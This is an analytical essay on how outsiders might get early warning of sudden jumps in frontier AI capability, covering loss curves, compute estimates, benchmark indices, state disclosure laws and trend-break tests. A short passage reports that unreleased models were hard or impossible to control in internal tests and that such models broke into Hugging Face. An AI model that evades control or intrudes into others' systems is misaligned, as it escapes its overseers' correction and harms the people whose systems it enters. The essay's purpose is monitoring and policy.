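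Another yardstick is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on loss, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has real units, but equal reductions in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. It also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it would miss a jump from that stage.

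Rankings are most of what survives the objection. If one model beats another across a wide range of tests, it is probably better, and people can often tell a large gap from a small one. That is enough to recognise a new developer at the frontier. A first success doesn't need a scale, because the model either completed the attack or did not. For a question such as whether AI has become a serious threat to computer security, the essay recommends concrete indicators like recorded incidents and insurance premiums. The objection does much more to weaken claims that one model is far above trend, or that the trend's slope has changed.

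Measuring a gap in months is more reliable for models that are behind than for models that are ahead. Kimi K3's score of 157.3 lay between two earlier records. The first model to beat that score was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, so K3 was about four and a half months behind. Rescaling the scores would not change that figure, because it depends only on which model scored higher and when each was released. For a record-breaking model, there is no earlier model to compare against, so the analyst has to extend the old trend line beyond existing scores. A line that is straight on one scale will curve on another, so the estimated lead depends on the scale. The analyst can confirm the lead only later, by counting how long other developers took to catch up.

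### Turning companies' promises into a test

Three leading developers have published thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, each worded differently. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, to two years' worth in one year, where automated research could plausibly be a large part of the cause. OpenAI's is a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a specific number.

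Anterola and colleagues combine these into one rule, under which a company crosses the threshold if its progress is at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. They justify the figures by comparing the extra progress each company's wording implies. If normal progress is *r* points a year, a year at double speed adds an extra *r* points. Five times the normal speed adds an extra 4*r* points a year, so it takes three months to gain the same amount.

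To run the test, the analyst divides the gain in score between two of a company's record-setting models by the time between their releases, then divides the result by the company's normal yearly rate. If the models came out less than three months apart, the analyst compares the new one with an older predecessor. The normal rate has to come from a fixed period in the past. Otherwise a steady acceleration would keep raising the normal rate, and the test might never detect the acceleration.

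Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Its immediate predecessor was only two months old, so Anterola and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier and scored 145. That 16-point gain is equivalent to 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate they used 16.4 points a year, the slope between two Claude models from early 2024 and early 2025. The ratio is 2.66, well short of the threshold of five, which Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to reach. A baseline that rests on two models is fragile, but the slope of 13.6 that Anthropic fitted to eight models gives a ratio of only 3.2.

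The rule has some weaknesses, most of which the paper acknowledges. A company could delay a release to lengthen the interval. Nobody can tell from the scores whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more computers, though faster progress may call for more caution either way. The test is also backward-looking, because a new model cannot have helped with the research that produced it.

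More seriously, equal extra progress does not make the two thresholds equivalent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's staff and internal data, and concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index scores behind that conclusion had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's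 mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A company that runs at double its normal speed will never reach five times that speed, however long the doubling lasts. Anterola and colleagues mean their rule as a minimum that every developer could accept, but it would miss the acceleration that Anthropic's policy describes. Counting months gained on a fixed baseline would avoid this. A year at double speed and three months at five times normal speed both put a company twelve months ahead of its old trend, so an alarm set at twelve months would catch both.

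## Where public signals of AI capability come from, and how they differ from market signals

An alarm set at twelve months of extra progress needs evidence to trigger it. The table lists the well-tried sources that analysts use in ordinary markets, what the Detroit car maker could learn from each about a rival, and the nearest counterpart for someone watching an AI company.

| Business source | What the car maker could learn | Nearest counterpart in AI |
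|---|---|---|
| Customers | What buyers like and what they would pay | Users and researchers who test a released model |
| Suppliers | Orders for parts that only a small car needs | Orders for AI chips and electrical equipment |
| Distributors | Instructions to make room for a new model | Websites that host an unnamed model before its launch |
| Trade shows | Prototypes and engineers' unguarded remarks | Conferences, demonstrations and preprints (papers posted before peer review) |
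| Prices | Discounts to clear old stock | Price cuts on older models, though cheaper computing also causes these |
| Patents | Research directions, usually 18 months after filing | Very little, since developers keep their best training methods secret |
| Job advertisements | Which skills the rival lacks | The same |
| Former staff | How the rival makes decisions, within legal limits | The same |

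The next table covers the main public sources on AI. Lead time is how long before the model's launch an outsider could have acted on the evidence. The figures are rough, because nobody has kept a systematic record.

| AI source | Who controls it | Usual lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test scores | Outside testers, once they have access | None: days or weeks after launch | Epoch AI's score of 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 |
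| Developers' model reports | The developer | None: usually launch day | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
| Preprints | Researchers and their employers | From nothing to more than a year | OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, October 2026 |
| Unnamed models on public leaderboards | The developer and the website | Days to weeks | "nano-banana", a Google image model, August 2025 |
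| Hiring | The employer | Many months to years | Meta's recruitment for its superintelligence lab, summer 2025 |
| Chip orders and shipments | Chip makers and their customers | Six months to two years | Anthropic's deal for up to a million Google chips, October 2025 |
| Data-centre imagery | Satellite companies | Six months to two years | Epoch AI's public database of large AI sites, launched in November 2025 |
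| Government testers' reports | The agency, which relies on the developer for access | Usually none for the public | The British AI Security Institute's trends report, December 2025 |
| Legally required disclosures | Lawmakers set the contents and the developer writes them | Usually none | Reports under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 |

Direct measurements of AI capability mostly appear on launch day or later. Signals that appear months earlier show that a company is preparing something, but not how good it will be. For example, outsiders could infer from Meta's very large pay offers in 2025 that the company wanted to catch up with its rivals, but not whether it would succeed.

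Independent scores are the best public evidence of what a single model can do, but they are slow to reveal a change in the trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the growth of the best index score to April 2024. Its data include a model from November 2025, so anyone who waited for that calculation learned of the change at least 19 months late.

Models tested under false names on public leaderboards are the closest thing to direct evidence before a launch. The website LMArena shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same request and ranks models by which answers they prefer. Developers sometimes enter a model under a false name to see how it performs. In August 2025 visitors noticed an unusually good image editor called "nano-banana", and on 26 August Google launched it as its own.

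Votes of this kind reward a pleasant style as well as ability, and a developer can exploit that. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, which differed substantially from the version it released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of why forecasters need independent tests. The research organisation RAND published this survey in April 2026. Three language models did most of the drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

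Developers' own reports contain results that nobody else could obtain at the time, but the developer picks the tests and the conditions. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that models often score substantially lower in outside evaluations than in the developers' own.

### How AI companies differ from ordinary rivals

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an analyst can read nearly everything they publish, which would be impractical in a market with hundreds of suppliers. But so few companies have produced very few past jumps, which makes any base rate unreliable. And if one of them stops publishing, outsiders lose sight of a large part of the frontier.

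Testing a rival's product is also much easier in AI. A car maker has to buy a competitor's car and take it apart, whereas thousands of people can question a new AI model within hours of its launch. Uncertainty about a released model shrinks quickly, so nearly all the value of early warning comes before release.

AI developers know less about their own products than most manufacturers do. Engineers choose an engine so that a car will reach a certain speed, but AI developers train a model and then test it to find out what it can do. The results depend partly on how hard the testers try, so Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) contains two sets of forecasts for benchmarks in programming, hacking and AI research, one for models with ordinary prompts and tools and one for models whose testers have optimised both. A jump can appear months after training,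 when somebody finds a better way to use a model, and until then even the developer's own staff have no signal to pass on.

Companies in any market bluff, but AI developers have unusually strong reasons both to overstate and to understate their capabilities. Looking strong attracts investors, customers and researchers, but it can also attract regulators if taken too far, and publishing details about their systems helps competitors. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

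An analyst can partly allow for this by asking how much a false signal would cost. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, summarises one of Kaplan's arguments against limits based on pretraining loss: a developer could make its loss look worse almost for free, since customers don't pay for low loss, but it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores to look weaker on a broad index of ability. The same reasoning applies to the public sources. A data centre is much better evidence that a company means what it says than a boastful post, because the post is free and building a data centre it didn't need would cost the company billions.

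Benchmarks also become less useful quickly, a problem with no close parallel in prices or sales figures. When MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many frontier models then scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to distinguish them well. On the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability, going from 97% to 99% represents slightly more progress than going from 27% to 50%. But on a 100-question test, going from 97% to 99% takes only two more correct answers, which could easily be luck, so an old benchmark may barely show a jump in capability.

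Harder tests help only temporarily. Sarma and colleagues named FrontierMath as a test designed to last far longer than most. Five months after their survey came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests moving to problems that nobody has solved. Such problems have no answer key to leak, and solving one is clearly newsworthy. But an unsolved problem may be slightly or vastly harder than the last one solved, so a list of solutions gives no trend line.

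### Computing power as an indicator

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. It became a popular indicator because models trained with more operations were generally better, and because outsiders can estimate it from chips and buildings:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

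Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 chips take about 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California and New York use to define a frontier model. An outsider usually cannot see how many chips were used to train a model or for how long. Satellite pictures and power permits might suggest that a site holds 100,000 chips. If an analyst assumes that all of them were used to train one model for 96 days, but only 30,000 were, the analyst will overestimate the model's compute more than threefold.

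In a rare disclosure that let outsiders check their estimates, Anthropic's Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

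One reply to that post shows how an estimate can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, and had checked the guess against the likely cost of running them for customers. After the disclosure, Nesov halved the number of chips. Nesov also dropped an assumption that Anthropic had trained the models in a less precise number format, which lets a chip do twice as many operations per second but would not be visible in a photograph of a data centre. Together the two changes reduce the estimate to about a quarter.

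An alarm based on a model's size would have missed record-setting Claude models in 2026 and raised a false alarm for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model when it launched in February 2025. According to 机器之心, GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, while OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 142.5. OpenAI had improved o1 mainly through reinforcement learning, which a count based on pretraining largely leaves out.

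Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single training run. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's figures, and the company benefits from a reputation for efficiency. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures also put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Since June, Anthropic has also asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

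Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, compute could still distinguish them from the rest, even though it is little help in comparing the others.

A company's total compute is easier to measure but no better at signalling a jump. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Besides training new models, that money pays for running experiments, generating training data and serving customers. Leading developers also expand almost continuously, whether or not a jump is coming, so a new data centre has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as a sign of a jump.

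Sarma and colleagues nevertheless rate compute trends among the three most robust signals of AI's direction, but by "robust" they mean consistent and independent, and they are interested in progress over years. Kaplan also still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Over a period of months, compute is most useful for judging which companies could plausibly reach the frontier, since that is very difficult without tens of thousands of advanced chips.

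### What unreleased models hide

Frontier developers use new models internally before launching them, and may never launch some. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that one such model had produced, which gave outsiders an unusually detailed look at the model. The mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

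OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so it produced about one family for every eleven attempts. Most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, so the model's success did not depend on using an enormous amount of computing on each problem.

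This was much stronger evidence of a jump than a typical company announcement. OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts, so readers could see how often the model had failed, and mathematicians could check the proofs. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI warned that the results without such code might contain mistakes (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported.

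The release still left out most of what an early warning analyst would want to know. It gave no launch date for the model and no indication of when OpenAI had finished training it. A security team could not tell from it whether the model was equally good at breaking into computers. OpenAI also chose when to publish, so an analyst who tested every public model in September would have seen no sign of these abilities.

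*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article published by the news site Axios on 24 November, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described to Axios recent breakthroughs that shocked researchers, and models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees doubted that the companies could release these models safely, and some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

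Axios also listed events that had given the public a glimpse of unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The employees were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But ten days later, Kaplan's article gave some numbers for Anthropic. The scores below, which 机器之心 took from the article's charts, use Anthropic's version of the index.

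| Model | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's strongest public model | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | Unreleased | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | Unreleased | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | Unreleased | 186.3 |

The November model was 6.9 points ahead of the best public one. That lead is about six months of progress at Anthropic's older rate of 13.6 points a year, or a little over three months at 1.9 times that rate, which is METR's estimate for the past year. Axios's claim was therefore right in direction, at least for Anthropic, though readers can disagree about whether a lead of three to six months counts as "far more powerful". For at least two months before its score became public, the September model had also outscored every model Anthropic sold.

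OpenAI's unreleased model is harder to place because the company published its pretraining loss but no score on the index. On a set of OpenAI's own code, the loss was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model in the same chart. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss on this code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous years. They left out the unreleased model, so the faster fall shows up in models that people could already use. OpenAI did not publish the figures until 22 November, so for about nine months only its own staff could see this change directly. The public index did not speed up nearly as much, so the practical importance of the change is uncertain.

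An AI model that its developer never releases can still help to build its successor or break into somebody else's computers. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." This problem hardly exists in an ordinary market, where a car that a rival never sells takes no customers from anyone. If developers stopped releasing their best models, the scores of public models would level off even if progress inside the companies was speeding up. An analyst who sees fewer launches therefore has to consider both that progress has slowed and that the companies are holding more back.

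### Measurements that only developers have

Sarma and colleagues surveyed methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability. They argue that yearly assessments will come too late if a major change is only a few years away. They recommend combining many imperfect signals and updating often, much as financial firms do.

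Only developers have the best signals. Sarma and colleagues single out the number of experiments that AI agents run, how those experiments fail, and the share of code and experimental design that comes from AI. This data would show whether AI was speeding up its own development, perhaps months before a stronger model came out. The survey proposes that companies start recording it in a standard format now so that they can later share it securely with regulators.

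Asking employees how much AI speeds up their work is a poor substitute for measuring it. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which experienced programmers used AI tools from early 2025. The programmers were 19% slower with the tools but believed they were 20% faster. Tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the gap between impression and measurement is a good reason to treat insiders' accounts of a speed-up with care.

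In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks that developers probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and urges them to publish the data. Outsiders would struggle to make these measurements themselves, because some techniques give large gains only in very large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group that could afford only the smaller run would conclude that the technique was barely worth using.

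Pretraining loss can give a developer an early signal of capability, since staff can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. For the same reason, it would not have shown the jump to reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At Anthropic's older rate, that 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress. An analyst with full access to one internal measure could therefore still be surprised by a jump in capability.

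Developers have begun to release some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of its AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a way to check the last of these. A company would log the purpose and chip-hours of every job its chips run, and publish audited totals. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown. They accept that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but argue that stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

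Such totals could serve as an early signal as well as a check on promises. If a developer suddenly moved a large share of its chips from serving customers to research, outsiders would know well before a launch that something had changed. Outsiders do not currently get these totals, and even if they did, the signal would be ambiguous, because the company might just have lost customers.

Independent evaluators inside the companies are another partial answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting them, according to 机器之心. These evaluators may not be able to publish the evidence they see. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them. The conclusions were useful, but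 readers had to take much of them on trust.

### What the state laws will reveal

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose some information. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027.

Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report usually comes out at launch, so it provides little lead time.

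The law also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have found in the internal use of their frontier models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. Both kinds of report could be excellent early signals, but the law exempts them from public-records requests. The public will get only a yearly summary of the incidents, without company names, starting in 2027. California's officials may therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model long before anyone else outside the company.

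New York's law sets the same revenue threshold and also requires safety frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits begin in 2028, too late to help spot any jump in the coming year.

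The threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves a gap, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. California still requires a safety framework from any company that has trained a model above the threshold, but it does not require a launch report for that company's smaller models, however capable they are. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more models, though better algorithms would presumably allow capable models to fall below that limit too.

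Neither California nor New York requires developers to publish their loss curves, the scores of their unreleased models or the share of their research that AI performs. A developer's safety framework may be the most useful public document for early warning. California's SB 53 gives large developers 30 days after a material change to their framework to publish the new version and their reasons. A company that adds a safeguard against an ability its public models lack may be planning far ahead, or may already have seen that ability in an unreleased model.

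## Testing published scores for a break in the trend

Published test scores arrive too late to warn of a single new model, but they can show that progress as a whole has sped up. An analyst who learns this within a few months still has time to prepare for the next models. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show a long trend. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score close to full marks. A new, very hard test has the opposite problem, because weak and very weak models both score 0%. Measuring a long trend therefore requires combining scores from many tests.

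### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give every model one number for its capability and every benchmark one number for its difficulty, much as chess websites rate both players and puzzles. An equation connects these numbers to test results:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

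- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its questions are all about equally hard.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit above that difficulty scores 73%, and a model 1.5 units above it scores 95%.

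The equation makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. A third model scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 2, the third model's capability is one unit above the easy test's difficulty and half a unit below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 1.5 units harder, and the new model is 1.5 units more capable than the old one.

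Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer results. They then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This meant estimating 253 numbers, about one for every five scores.

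The scores determine only differences, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's index rescales these values so that the two models score 130 and 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. Epoch AI says the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

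This calculation doesn't use release dates, so any bend in the trend has to come from the scores. The capability of record-setting models since 2023 still rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units (about 13 index points) a year.

A single number can't show how a model's abilities differ across tasks. Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images. If a company improved only its models' programming, averaging would hide part of the gain in the index.

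Companies could also create a false jump by training models for the tests they advertise. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers had reported with benchmarks they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, so the difference is not good evidence of gaming.

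### How quickly the test finds an acceleration

Ho and colleagues look for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the scores of record-setting models, letting the computer choose where the bend goes. They divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. If the ratio is above a set threshold, the test raises an alarm.

Nobody knows the true pace of AI progress, so the researchers tried the test on simulated data. In the simulation, described in Appendix D, capability rises steadily and then speeds up in a chosen year, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. The appendix's example has 600 models and 30 benchmarks over about ten years. Each model has scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers keep only scores between 5% and 95%. The test has to detect the acceleration from those scores alone.

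With a moderate amount of noise, the test found a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The test took almost as long to find an eightfold speed-up as a twofold one.

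Two to three months is probably optimistic for real data. In the appendix's example, all 600 models lie close to one rising line, with a typical scatter of 0.05 units, or about one index point. Most real models are smaller or cheaper and score well below the record. Epoch AI's index had 13 record-setting reasoning models in the 21 months to June 2026, or about two every three months, and two new points are too few to estimate a slope well. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a typical record-setter would be only 3.5 points above the old line after three months, which in June 2026 would still have been inside Epoch's 90% prediction interval.

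The simulation also assumes a sudden break. In a summary of the paper on Epoch AI's website, Ho and colleagues note that real accelerations may be more gradual and need other methods to detect.

The more serious problem is false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran the test on synthetic data with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They refer readers to Appendix D for a detailed analysis, but the appendix contains none. It also lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times, while the main text reports results for 2, 4 and 8. An analyst therefore cannot look up the false alarm rate for a particular set of real scores.

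Ho and colleagues call the detection method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. They suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive gradually. This would help because rerunning an ordinary test after every release adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What an alarm means

Suppose that 10% of the periods an analyst checks contain a real acceleration, and that the test catches 90% of them. Both figures are assumptions. One or two breaks in the 20 quarters since the end of 2021 would give a base rate of 5% to 10%, and nobody has measured the test's detection rate on real accelerations. In 1,000 periods, the test would catch 90 of the 100 real accelerations, and the false alarms would come from the other 900 periods.

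| False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (lowest) | 90 | 126 | 42% |
| 38% (average) | 90 | 342 | 21% |
| 54% (highest) | 90 | 486 | 16% |

At the average false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm only doubles the probability of an acceleration, from 10% to 21%. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 38%, or about 2.4. To reach even odds, the analyst would need another independent clue with a likelihood ratio of about 4, or a test with a false alarm rate of 10%.

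The absence of an alarm would be more informative. At the average rate, 568 periods would pass without one, and only 10 of those would contain an acceleration, so the probability of an acceleration would fall from 10% to just under 2%. But this depends heavily on the assumed 90% detection rate. If the test caught only half of real accelerations, an alarm would raise the probability to 13% and its absence would lower it to 8%, so neither result would change the estimate much.

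### The 2024 acceleration in hindsight

When Ho and colleagues ran the test on real scores, it placed a bend in spring 2024. Record capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 afterwards. They give the ratio as 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2, so the test did not officially detect the acceleration even with more than a year of later data. A test with a threshold of 2 will miss an exact doubling about half the time if its estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

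Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the bend to mid-2024. Epoch AI's date of April 2024 comes from a similar analysis of models up to December 2025. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April fitted best. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

The fit uses only 17 record-setting models, too few to date the break to the day. When Epoch refitted the line to random resamples of the data, 90% of the break dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the speed-ups fell between 1.3 and 3.1 times. The bent line beat a straight one in 80% to 90% of resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised its extra complexity. Epoch did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

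April 2024 is a strange date for the break, because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning models until September. The date may be early because Epoch AI fitted a line that can bend but not jump. If scores jump and then climb faster, such a line has to start bending before the jump. Epoch AI's later analysis illustrates this by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. In September 2024 the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, but extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. An analyst who took the date of the bend literally would look for its cause in the wrong months.

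### Which abilities sped up

In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration depended on the choice of curve or measure. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures. The curves included a straight line, a line with a bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. For each measure, Epoch fitted the curves to the early scores, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added one more score and repeated the test. This guards against favouring flexible curves, which can fit old data well but forecast badly.

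| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Length of software tasks | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Programming with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it will be in a few years. Using separate lines also requires knowing that the distinction between the two kinds of model matters, which was still a guess in September 2024.

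WeirdML may be an exception because developers had not focused on training models to work with so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so the test could also have missed a real break.

The other three measures are mostly about programming and mathematics. A computer can check whether a program runs or an answer is correct, which makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. A choice of research direction is much harder to score automatically, so progress there may not have sped up as much. An alarm based on these measures would mainly detect jumps in programming and mathematics. That may be enough for a software security team, but not for someone who worries about AI's ability to plan research or persuade voters.

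A high score on the index does not guarantee good work either. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What an analyst could have known at the time

All of these studies looked back at 2024. Someone watching the same scores as they came out would have had much less evidence. Epoch's index did not exist yet, but its later scores give a good idea of what was available at the time.

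| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The record stands at 127.6, only 1.4 points above GPT-4's score 13 months earlier |
| September 2024 | o1-mini scores four points above the old line, but within its usual scatter |
| December 2024 | o1 scores more than eight points above the old line, well outside the scatter |
| March 2025 | METR reports a possible speed-up in time horizons |
| December 2025 | Ho and colleagues estimate a speed-up of 1.95 times |
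| April 2026 | Epoch AI finds strong evidence of an acceleration on three of four measures |

On the date that now marks the break, progress looked unusually slow. A gain of 1.4 points in 13 months was well below even the old trend. The scores were also imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-4 Turbo, which set the April record, was almost six points wide, equal to about a year of progress at the old pace.

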